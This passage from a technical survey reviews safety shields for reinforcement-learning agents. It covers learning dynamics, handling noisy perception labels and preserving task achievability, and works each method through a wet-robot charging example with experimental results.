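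Omi and colleagues report near-minimal violations in this world, in a shooting game and in the fine-tuning of a language model. The agent needs few training samples to adapt to each new rule. But a habit is harder to inspect than an automaton. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may keep doing so after the rule changes, and there is no transition table to show why.

Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, learn formulas but use them to speed up training. In one pair of tasks, a robot must stay in a green region for four time units in the first task and five in the second, then reach a yellow region. The method infers a formula for each task from labelled runs, matches their corresponding parts, and starts training on the second task with the action values learned on the first. This reduced the experience needed by up to a factor of ten,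 in addition to a similar reduction from tracking progress through the formula. The method also needs labelled runs from the new task, so it isn't zero-shot in the sense that matters for safety.

### Learning, transfer and enforcement together

None of the works covered here combines learning a rule from demonstrations or judgements, carrying it into a new environment and enforcing it there with a shield. ILCL comes closest to the first two steps, and *Comp-LTL* to the third.

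| Work | Was the rule learned? | Was the policy retrained for the new task? | Was the rule enforced or penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | yes, from demonstrations | yes | penalised |
| Kim and colleagues | yes, from demonstrations of ten tasks | no new task tested | penalised |
| Xu and Topcu | yes, from labelled runs of both tasks | yes, with a head start | neither; the formula guided training |
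| Omi and colleagues | no | yes, with few samples | penalised |
| *One Subgoal at a Time* | no | no | penalised during training |
| Liu and colleagues | no | no | enforced, by refusing unsuitable skills |
| Bergeron and colleagues | no | no | enforced, by planning in the product |

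## Experiments in environments whose dynamics are unknown

A learned automaton specifies what a robot must not do, but not how the robot moves in a new building, where the floor may be slippery and other vehicles may get in the way. Without that information, a shield can't compute which actions keep the rule satisfiable. Some researchers estimate the missing dynamics in advance, others learn them while the agent explores, and others plan for every model consistent with the data, but all of them take the safety rule as given.

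### Comparing the risks of actions

A probabilistic shield can let the wet robot risk a slippery path to the dryer that a zero-risk shield would block. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues permits an action a if δ · v(a) is no larger than the risk of the safest action, where v(a) is the lowest risk achievable after taking a. Unlike a fixed limit on v(a), this rule never causes a deadlock.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) also uses a relative threshold, but applies it to the probability of staying safe, 1 − v(a). The shield permits an action if this probability is at least λ times the highest probability among the available actions. The table applies the three tests to a wet robot in two places, with invented risks.

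| Where the robot is | Risk of each action | δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | Safety ratio, λ = 0.95 | Fixed limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At J, with a slippery path to D | stay 0, W 0, D 0.02, C 1 | stay, W | stay, W, D | stay, W, D |
| On a slope above a charger | stay 0.10, climb 0.12, turn 0.30 | stay, climb | stay, climb | none |

On the slope, the fixed limit leaves the robot with no allowed action. The δ-shield avoids a deadlock at J, where it allows two actions, but the robot can't reach the dryer with them. Because staying put at J carries no risk, the δ-shield blocks every action there that carries any risk, for any δ above 0.

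If no action meets a fixed risk limit, Könighofer and colleagues' online shield falls back on the safest one. This avoids deadlock, but the risk can then exceed the limit.

These tests also don't account for risks the agent has already taken. A robot that makes 20 decisions, each with an independent 5% chance of a violation, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of breaking the rule at least once. Jansen and colleagues describe a stricter shield that assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. A fixed limit on the resulting violation probability would hold whatever the agent did next, but they warn that it could cause deadlocks and restrict the agent too much.

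### Reusing a model of how others behave

In Jansen and colleagues' warehouse simulation, a controlled forklift collects packages while other forklifts use the same corridors. To model the other forklifts, the researchers observed each one in small, separate arenas and counted how often it took each route, given its rough position relative to the controlled forklift. The resulting model doesn't depend on exact positions, so it can be combined with any floor plan.

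The agent delivered every package in 16% of 300 training episodes without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the eight nearest. The method assumes that vehicles in the new warehouse behave like those in the small arenas.

Könighofer and colleagues also start with a model, but they analyse it in parts as the robot moves. While the robot travels along a corridor, their online shield computes the risks at the next junction, considering only situations that could arise within a few steps. If another vehicle chooses its route in the meantime, the shield can update the result. This suits large or changing buildings, but the computation may not finish before the robot arrives, so the robot must be able to wait safely.

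They tested online shielding on a two-player version of Snake. The shield improved performance during learning in every case. But in most experiments, policies trained with the shield were less safe once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the agent had been penalized for each blocked action. The shield is therefore still needed after training, and its model has to remain accurate for as long as the robot runs.

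### Learning an automaton of the environment

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model and build one while the agent trains:

1. Record the agent's actions and their observed results as branches of a tree.
2. Merge points in the tree that have behaved alike, which turns it into an automaton of the environment.
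3. Combine this automaton with the given safety automaton and compute a shield.
4. Continue training under the shield, and rebuild it regularly from the new data.

Merging lets the shield prevent some accidents that haven't happened yet. Suppose two junctions have behaved alike so far, and the robot has hit a wall by turning left at one of them. If the learner merges them, the shield blocks the left turn at the other as well.

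The standard merging algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict the merger, so with little data it treats many different places as the same and makes the shield block harmless moves. Waga and colleagues also require the two states to share a sufficiently long sequence of actions and results. Their shield assumes that an untried action leads to a safe state, so the agent can try it, whereas an ordinary shield would block the action because no recorded transition shows that it is safe.

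The agent can therefore make a new kind of mistake at least once. The safety guarantee applies only when the learned automaton includes everything the real environment can do. The method also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's observed move together determine what happens next, so the researchers removed other randomness from their test environments.

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs for each method on each task. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven. In a car-racing game, it reduced the number of these episodes by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a 5-by-5 grid shared with another robot, the average number fell by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

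The effect on the finished controllers also varied. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%. In the 5-by-5 grid, it fell from 80% to 73%, and the mean reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked some useful exploration there.

Tappler and colleagues allow for random slips. They begin with a one-state model and a shield that permits everything. After each batch of episodes, they learn a new MDP from all the episodes so far and compute a new shield from it. Their algorithm merges two states if statistical tests find no significant difference between what happened after each. In slippery grid worlds, the shields prevented many violations as the models improved, but the agent had no protection during the first batch.

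Neither method can correct a mistake in the rule, because the recorded runs show only how the environment behaves.

### Planning for every model that fits the data

A designer with a simulator can measure the dynamics before the robot enters the building. The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* samples each action in each state many times and turns the counts into intervals for the transition probabilities. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals.

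Suppose the simulated robot moves from J towards D N times and never slides. With the paper's Clopper–Pearson intervals, the upper limit on the probability of a slide is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N),

where τ is the permitted chance that this interval is wrong. For 95% confidence in all the intervals together, with 50 possible transitions, τ is 0.05/50 = 0.001.

| Moves without a slide | Upper limit on the slide probability |
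|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.76% |
| 10,000 | 0.076% |

A shield that allows at most a 1% risk would have to block this move until the designer had 757 samples without a slide. The limit never reaches zero, so samples alone can't justify the move under a shield that allows no risk. The designer also needs to know which transitions are possible, or to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If every possible slide has a probability of at least 5%, 149 moves without a slide are enough to rule slides out at the same confidence level.

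The shield also limits the risk over a whole run. The run starts with a risk budget p, and the shield permits a choice only if the worst-case expected budget afterwards is no larger than the current one. Suppose p is 5% and each trip from J to the dryer carries a slide risk of up to 2%. The first successful trip leaves a budget of

(0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.031,

and the second leaves about 0.011. That is too little for a third trip, so the shield permits it only as part of a random choice, with a probability of at most 0.54. The total risk over the three trips is then 5%. With the budget spent, a wet robot at J can never go to the dryer again, and its task is blocked. For a robot that charges every day, the designer would have to set a budget for a limited period, such as a week.

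The paper proves that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield has a violation probability of at most p. Under further conditions, as the intervals narrow, the best reward available under the shield also approaches the best that any safe policy could achieve. The 95% confidence applies to all the intervals jointly. If one is wrong, the same modelling error can affect every run.

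The experiments used two versions each of Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs. The researchers sampled each state–action pair between 10 and 20,000 times. They also tested shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. Those shields often earned high rewards, but with small and medium samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields reached that level whenever the method could construct one. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals too wide to construct any shield that met the requirement. As the samples grew, the rewards under robust shields approached those under a shield that used the exact model.

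Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. Even if none of the 15 had a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

A learned safety automaton doesn't increase the number of samples needed, because its transitions are already known. The five-cell map has 13 state–action pairs, so sampling each one 20,000 times would take 260,000 simulated moves. A physical robot would take far too long to make that many moves.

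### Estimating probabilities during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts every episode in the same state, so the method doesn't require a simulator that can start in any state. The agent already knows which transitions are possible and estimates their probabilities as it trains.

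The graph is enough to solve the deterministic safety game, so a designer could build a zero-risk shield before collecting any data. Estimating the probabilities is worthwhile when that shield would keep the agent from completing the task or reduce its reward too much.

In the standard set-up, the adaptive shield permits an action if its estimated worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. It updates its estimates after every 1,000 episodes.

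On about one step in 20, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. Brorholt and colleagues allow this because a cautious shield can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that could show the rarely tried action is harmless. In two of the five test environments, an agent that explored only permitted actions failed to find better routes.

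This exploration would sometimes send the wet robot to the charger. The robot has four actions at J, so a random choice sends it there one time in four. If it passes through J wet once per episode, these random steps alone would cause about 12 violations in 1,000 episodes, however accurate the shield had become.

The table gives the final policies' average results over 100 repetitions.

| Environment | Main hazard | Mean reward | Unsafe episodes |
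|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | slipping into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | slipping on the more rewarding of two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | drifting into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield given the exact probabilities. Unshielded agents generally had more violations. In the aircraft task, the final policy exceeded 5% risk even though the shield assumed the worst probabilities consistent with its estimates. The agent had found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data on it, so that route looked safer than alternatives it had hardly explored.

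Before the first update, almost every action looked too risky, and the shield relied mainly on its fallback. After one or two updates, the shield could usually find actions that met the 5% limit, except in the aircraft task, where the other plane's random movements took more data to learn. The first update also temporarily reduced rewards in three environments, because it changed the permitted actions and the agent had to adjust.

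More frequent updates didn't reliably help. In the antlion task, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the mean reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. A shield built from so little data may have kept the agent on a poor route. In the gravity task, the same change eliminated unsafe episodes but lowered the reward from 8.27 to −2.32.

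The number of steps the shield looks ahead mattered even more. In the crossroads task, each road takes 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent chose the more rewarding road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it always took the safe road. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

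### Shielding with an exact model

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) demonstrates shielding with a correct model. Its software, TempestPy, adds shields to standard reinforcement-learning programs. The paper also introduces MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery tiles and moving adversaries to MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds. MiniGridSafe automatically generates the shield's model from the same description as the environment, so the model matches the environment.

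In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The researchers compared agents whose shields had risk limits of 1% and 0.1% with an unshielded agent, averaging results over five runs. With either limit, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava.

The other test used a shield with a limit of zero, based on the assumption that an adversary would always make the most dangerous move. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively.

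Strict limits didn't prevent the agent from learning its task in these tests, though both maps had a sufficiently safe route to the goal. The poor rewards in some experiments with estimated models may therefore come partly from uncertainty about the dynamics. The software has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small environments.

### Early violations and zero-shot enforcement

The methods differ most in what happens before the shield has a useful model:

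| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Violations while learning the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic shielding (Waga and colleagues) | the rule and how to read the labels | possible from the start; an average of 5,623 undesired episodes in the 5-by-5 grid |
| Iterative shielding (Tappler and colleagues) | the rule and how to read the labels | no protection in the first batch, then fewer as the model improves |
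| Adaptive shielding (Brorholt and colleagues) | which transitions are possible | possible throughout training, since about one step in 20 ignores the shield |
| Robust shielding | a simulator with the right dynamics | only in the simulator |
| TempestPy (Pranger and Könighofer) | an exact model | none needed, because there are no dynamics to learn |

All five are zero-shot in the sense that they could use a learned rule without new feedback about it, because the automaton detects violations from the labels. But the first three can't reliably enforce the rule when the robot first arrives. They may suit a rule against bumping into walls, but not a rule against charging while wet, where the first violation could start a fire. For that rule, the designer needs a trustworthy model before the robot starts, or at least a graph from which to compute a zero-risk shield.

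Experimenters can sometimes collect the missing data without breaking the rule. The rule allows a dry robot to enter the charger, so they could place a dry robot at J and safely count how often it slides on the way to the dryer. The count would also apply to a wet robot, as long as wet wheels don't slip more often than dry ones.

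## Proofs and experiments on unreliable labels

The methods for learning unknown dynamics all assume that the labels are right. In a new building, a camera and a classifier may have to recognise the water, the dryers and the chargers, and they will sometimes misidentify them. If they miss water, the shield can let a wet robot charge, as in the earlier example.

### Why one misread cell has lasting effects

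Under a rule without memory, such as "never enter lava", a mislabeled cell affects only decisions about that cell. The wet-robot rule depends on the past, so a wrong label can also affect later decisions through the automaton's state. Suppose a wet robot passes a heating vent and the classifier labels the cell {dryer}. The automaton moves from "wet" to "dry" and stays there as long as the labels are empty. The shield then uses the masks for a dry robot and will let it into the charger, even if the classifier labels every other cell on the way correctly.

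| Error | State recorded | Effect on the mask | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed water | dry, though the robot is wet | permits charging while wet | entering water again, or a real dryer |
| False dryer while wet | dry, though the robot is wet | permits charging while wet | entering water again, or a real dryer |
| False water while dry | wet, though the robot is dry | blocks the charger | the next dryer label |
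| Missed dryer while wet | wet, though the robot is dry | blocks the charger | the next dryer label |
| False charger while wet | violated | permits nothing | a person who resets the automaton |

Suppose a wet robot crosses 20 cells on its way to the charger, and at each one the classifier has an independent 5% chance of reporting a dryer that isn't there. The chance of at least one false reset is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

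To bring this down to 5%, the error rate per cell would have to be about 0.26%, or about 0.026% for a journey of 200 cells.

A classifier that is right 95% of the time can produce many false dryer labels. If 20 of a building's 400 cells have dryers, the classifier finds 19 of them but also reports a dryer at 19 of the other 380 cells, so half of its dryer labels are false.

The 64% figure is correct only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. If the classifier always mistakes one vent for a dryer, passing that vent 20 times is no riskier than passing it once, but the error will recur on every run that passes it.

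### Tracking a belief over automaton states

Instead of recording a single automaton state, the designer can keep a belief b, which gives each state a probability. If the classifier gives each possible label σ a probability m(σ), the simplest update is

b′(q′) = the sum of b(q) · m(σ) over all pairs (q, σ) with δ(q, σ) = q′.

If the robot is certainly wet and the classifier gives {dryer} a probability of 0.1, the new belief is 0.1 for "dry" and 0.9 for "wet". A shield can then permit charging only when "dry" is probable enough.

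*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this update fails. Its automata are reward machines, which specify rewards rather than safety constraints, and no shield blocks actions, but the agent still has to track an automaton's state from uncertain labels.

In one of their examples, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It digs in a cell that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there again, the update treats the second dig as an independent 30% chance and raises the belief that the robot has gold to 51%. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 97% after ten digs. The correct probability is still 30%, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

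The wet robot could get permission to charge in the same way. If the classifier gives J a 5% chance of being a dryer and the robot stays there, the belief that it is dry rises to 64% after 20 readings and 95% after 59, even though it is still wet.

The update also can't use later observations to correct an earlier guess about a label. Suppose a dry robot enters a cell with a dark patch that has a 50% chance of being water, and a clearer view on the next step shows that the patch was a shadow. The belief in "wet" stays at 50%, because only the "dryer" label moves probability from "wet" to "dry". Li and colleagues prove that when the agent can't fully observe its environment, no single-step classifier, however accurate, can make this update correct in general.

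Their alternative is to train a neural network to predict the automaton's state from the whole history of observations, so it can learn which readings are linked. They compared it with the step-by-step belief and with a "naive" method that treats the classifier's most likely label as true. The test environments were the gold mine, a road with a traffic light, a kitchen with three chores and a simulated robot car that had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The classifiers and the history-based network learned from 2,000 episodes per environment, except in the gold mine, where the researchers set the probabilities by hand.

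With the history-based method, agents learned about as quickly and earned about as much as agents given the true labels. The other methods sometimes failed badly:

- On the road, the naive agent often drove through the junction in reverse. Its camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light, and since red was less than 50% likely, the method recorded that it had not run a red light.
- In the kitchen task, the step-by-step agent often wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the update counted this chance again at every step. After ten steps, the belief that a given chore was done had reached 98%.

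As with missed water, a shield's log would show no violation at the traffic light.

The history-based network predicts the states of one automaton, so a designer with a new rule has to train it again. Retraining requires histories with correct labels, but no new feedback about the rule, because the automaton can compute the correct states from those labels. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as a classifier for the traffic-light environment without training it for the task. It did nearly as well as a classifier trained on that environment, but only with the two methods that update step by step.

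Label noise can also corrupt the automaton itself if the learner builds it from noisy runs. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for reward machines, so it also concerns rewards and not safety. Its method, Prob-IRM, penalises a candidate machine for each recorded run it fails to explain, and looks for the machine with the lowest total of size and penalties. This favours explaining the runs whose labels are least uncertain. When the agent produces a run that the current machine probably doesn't accept, the method learns a new machine. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents given hand-written machines. For a safety rule, however, an uncertain run that the method leaves unexplained could be the only example of a violation.

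### Permitting only what is safe for every plausible reading

*Conformal prediction* replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use these sets in a shield:

1. Compute a shield as if perception were perfect.
2. Collect calibration images for which the true state is known, and score how poorly the classifier's output fits each true state.
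3. Choose a cut-off that about 95% of the calibration images meet.
4. For each new image, form the set of all states that meet the cut-off.
5. Permit an action only if the shield from step 1 permits it in every state in the set.

Scarbro and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway using a camera, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator standing in for the aircraft. The classifier had to recognise 15 states, one for each combination of five distances from the line and three headings, and the robot could go straight, left or right. They collected 5,500 images and kept 15% of them for calibration. They then used a model checker to calculate how often the shielded system would fail or deadlock in up to 30 steps, given the classifier's error rates.

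The conformal shield generally failed less often than an ordinary shield that relied on the classifier's best guess. With 95% coverage, it could also complete more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets of states were larger and often no action was safe for every state in the set, so the robot deadlocked and completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

A coverage of 95% applies to a single image, not a whole run. If misses are independent, the chance that all 20 sets in a run contain the true state is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If misses are dependent, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole run, however the misses are related, would take 99.75% coverage on each image, because the chance of any miss would then be at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%.

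The 5% is also an average over all kinds of images. If images of water make up 5% of the data, a classifier could miss the water in every one of them and still have 95% coverage.

The coverage guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, but a shield changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images under the shield and repeating the process. They leave both this procedure and a proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work.

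To use conformal sets with the wet-robot rule, the shield has to keep a set of possible automaton states and update each state with every label in the latest prediction set. If a wet robot's prediction set at the vent is {empty label, dryer}, the updated set of states contains both "wet" and "dry", so the shield still blocks the charger.

### Intervals for perception errors

A set of possible states ignores how likely each one is. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use probabilities, but allow for the fact that the classifier's error rates are themselves estimates. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent receives only imperfect observations of the state. An interval POMDP gives a range for the probability of each observation. The shield works as follows:

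1. From labelled data, count how often each true state produces each classifier output, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each probability.
2. Keep a lower and an upper limit on the current probability of each state. The limits together define an "envelope" of possible beliefs.
3. After each action, update the envelope using the known dynamics.
4. After each observation, apply Bayes' rule with the least and most favourable error rates in the intervals to get new limits.
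5. For each action, find the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the envelope, that a perfect-perception shield would permit it. Permit the action if this probability is at least β.

A small example from the paper can be restated for the wet robot. Suppose the probability that the robot is dry lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a moisture sensor then gives the reading "dry". The sensor gives this reading with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the robot is dry and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is wet. The lowest possible probability that the robot is dry is now

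(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. The shield permits charging if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6.

The model treats sensor errors as independent given the true state. With these numbers, six "dry" readings in a row would raise the lower limit above 0.95. If the sensor is stuck on "dry", the last five readings add no information, but the shield still counts them as evidence, which is the same mistake made by the robot that keeps digging in one place.

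Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee for a run of H steps. Suppose that each action permitted by the perfect-perception shield keeps the system in a chosen safe set with probability at least γ. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the system stays in that set for the whole run with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

The intervals contain the true error rates at a confidence level the designer chooses. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 36%. To guarantee 95%, β would have to be about 0.997.

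The researchers tested several shields, running 200 simulations for each setting. The taxiing task had 16 states and 16 possible observations, based on errors from a real perception system. A grid world with obstacles had 50 states but only three possible observations. The table gives each shield's results at the β with the fewest failures.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: deadlocked | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: deadlocked |
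|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One belief, using estimated error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Full envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

In the taxiing task, the full envelope had fewer failures than the single belief and slightly more completed runs, 53% against 49%. In the obstacle task, it reduced failures from 16% to 6%, but it also reduced completed runs from 32% to 14%. The reported failure rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the best of nine values of β after seeing the results. At β = 0.95, the envelope shield failed in 34% of taxiing runs, which is within the 64% that the guarantee allows but too high for use at an airport.

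The shield from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, which tracks only the set of possible states, blocked almost every taxiing run at the first step. Scarbro and Mangal also compared their method, the envelope shield, with the conformal shield, using perception data from the earlier taxiing study. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, deadlocked in 85.5% and completed 2%. The envelope shield failed in 32% and deadlocked in 46%.

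The extra computation isn't always worthwhile. In a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, every shield tested completed 97% to 99% of runs. The full envelope was too slow to use in that task or in a refuelling task with 344 states.

### Probabilistic logic shields

The conformal and interval shields both end in a yes-or-no decision about each action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead make an action less likely the more dangerous it appears. Their shield combines sensor probabilities with logical rules to compute P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. It then reweights the agent's policy π:

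π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the average of P(safe | s, a) over the actions that π might choose.

In the earlier masking example, the half-trained policy at J gives 0.7 to C, 0.2 to D, and 0.05 each to W and staying put. If the robot is wet with probability 0.9, going to C is safe with probability 0.1 and the other actions are certainly safe. The average probability of safety under this policy is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, so the new probability of going to C is 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19. The chance of a safe action rises from 37% to 83%.

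Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers the chance of a safe action, as judged by the shield's own model. If p is the model's probability of safety for an action drawn from π, the average probability is E[p] before reweighting and E[p²]/E[p] afterwards. The average never falls, because E[p²] is at least E[p]².

However, reweighting does not set a limit on the risk. If the policy gives C a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest among the safe actions, the reweighted probability of C is still about 0.91. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training for policies that are unsafe according to the model. A designer who needs a firm limit would still have to block C outright whenever the risk is too high.

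The experiments tested the probabilistic shield on collecting stars near fires, a version of Pac-Man and a car-racing game. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five random seeds. The noisy sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. One baseline was a shield that rounds every sensor probability to 0 or 1, so that a 40% chance of fire counts as no fire. With noisy sensors, the probabilistic shield led to 24.5% fewer violations than the rounding shield and 51.3% fewer than no shield, and earned slightly higher rewards.

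With perfect sensors, the probabilistic shield had 25.7% fewer violations than the rounding shield, about the same advantage as with noisy sensors. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the way it trains the policy rather than from handling sensor noise. In the racing game, the rounding shield caused 18% more violations than no shield even with perfect sensors, because the sensors didn't capture the car's inertia.

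The shield in these tests normally looked only one step ahead. In Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead lowered the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, but at four steps a single evaluation took 27 seconds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid this slow computation by learning how safe a whole manoeuvre is, such as driving to the next junction. When they trained the safety estimate in advance, their shield had 98% fewer violations than a one-step shield in a simulated town where the agent sometimes had to repeat its previous move.

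Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so their experiments don't test label errors. Their method multiplies each step's probability of being safe, which treats the risks as independent. If ten steps each have a 1% risk because of the same doubtful reading, the true overall risk is 1%, but multiplying gives almost 10%. Treating linked readings as independent would therefore make the shield too cautious, although it made the digging robot overconfident.

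### Learning the labels from verdicts on whole runs

Labelling thousands of images is slow, so a designer may try to learn the *grounding*, the match between propositions and what the sensors detect, from sparser feedback. If the automaton is known and people say only whether each run as a whole broke the rule, the learner can train a classifier whose labels produce the same verdicts when fed to the automaton. Neural reward machines use this idea with rewards in place of safety verdicts.

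A wrong grounding can agree with all the feedback. On the original five-cell map, suppose the classifier learns that both S and W contain water, when only W does. A robot that starts at S has to cross W to reach the charger, so it gets wet on the way whether or not S contains water. The grounding gives the correct verdict on every run from S, so feedback on those runs can't reveal the mistake. But on the map with a dry footbridge from S to C and no dryer, the shield would treat the robot as wet from the start and block a task that takes one safe move.

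Another wrong grounding is more dangerous. Suppose the classifier learns that S contains water and W doesn't, perhaps because it associates "water" with the yellow paint at the starting point. The classifier still gives the right verdict on the short route, S–W–J–C, and on the route through the dryer, S–W–J–D–J–C. In a building with real water but no yellow paint, the automaton would stay in "dry" and the shield would let a wet robot charge.

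Feedback on one more run, S–W–J–D–J–W–J–C, would expose this second error. In this run the robot dries off, gets wet again and then charges, which breaks the rule, but the wrong grounding accepts it. One picture of S labeled "not water" would rule out both wrong groundings. A few direct labels for the cells that the automaton's verdicts don't distinguish may therefore help more than many additional runs.

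### When the classifier meets a new building

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change after training. In a control shift, the robot visits different places, or the same places in different proportions. This can invalidate a conformal guarantee, but it leaves the error rate for each kind of cell unchanged, so the intervals remain valid. In a deployment shift, the error rates themselves change, for example because a polished floor looks like water under the new lighting. The intervals allow for small changes in these rates, but the guarantee fails if a new rate lies outside its interval.

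A designer can check for this by collecting labelled images in the new building. A 20-cell journey needs a false-dryer rate below 0.26%. Showing this with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval takes about 1,440 images of cells without dryers, with no false labels among them. Zero-shot enforcement doesn't remove the need for this work, although people don't have to teach the rule again.

The meaning of a label can also change while the classifier works as trained. Every machine that looked like a dryer dried the robot in the building where people taught the rule, but in the new building a dryer may be switched off, or the classifier may recognise a hand dryer that is too small to help. Measuring accuracy on pictures won't reveal the problem, because people would label these machines as dryers too. The rule needs a proposition that is true when the robot has dried off, and a moisture sensor on the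 robot measures that more directly than a camera.

### When caution about labels blocks the task

Suppose a wet robot reaches D, the classifier gives {dryer} a probability of 0.9, and the shield requires a 95% chance that the robot is dry before it may charge. The shield therefore blocks the charger at first. If the robot waits for another image and the update treats it as independent evidence, the belief rises to 0.99 and the shield permits charging. But if the uncertainty is about whether the machine is a dryer, a second image adds almost no information. A shield that accounts for this will keep the belief near 0.9, and it will block the task if D is the only dryer.

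A set-based shield has the same problem if the prediction set at D always includes the empty label. "Wet" then remains possible forever, and the robot may never charge. The designer can check for this in advance by running the earlier test of whether the task is achievable, using sets of possible automaton states instead of single states.

Better evidence can unblock the task without lowering the threshold. Suppose the robot's own moisture sensor reads "dry" 80% of the time when the robot is dry and 10% of the time when it is wet, and its errors are unrelated to the camera's. After one "dry" reading, the probability that the robot is dry is

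(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99.

Dryers and chargers rarely move, so a person can also mark them on the map and check that they work. As long as the robot knows its position, it then needs the camera only to recognise water. The designer still has to choose how sensitive the classifier should be. For example, a more sensitive setting might reduce missed water from 5% to 1% but raise false reports on dry floor from 1% to 10%. A robot that crosses 20 dry cells would then have an 88% chance of at least one false report, if the errors are independent. A false report usually just sends the robot on a detour to a dryer, but it blocks the task if there is no dryer.

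## Experiments on shields that keep the task achievable

Even with correct labels and an open route to the charger, a safety shield doesn't stop the robot from entering a place from which it can never charge. Two projects from 2025 use shields that prevent the agent from making its goal unreachable. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* also repairs the specification when the environment behaves unexpectedly. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also push the agent towards its goal if the agent neglects the goal for too long.

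### Assumptions, guarantees and recurring goals

GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", is a restricted form of LTL. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", a GR(1) specification has the form

(θₑ ∧ □ρₑ ∧ □◇Jₑ) → (θₛ ∧ □ρₛ ∧ □◇Jₛ).

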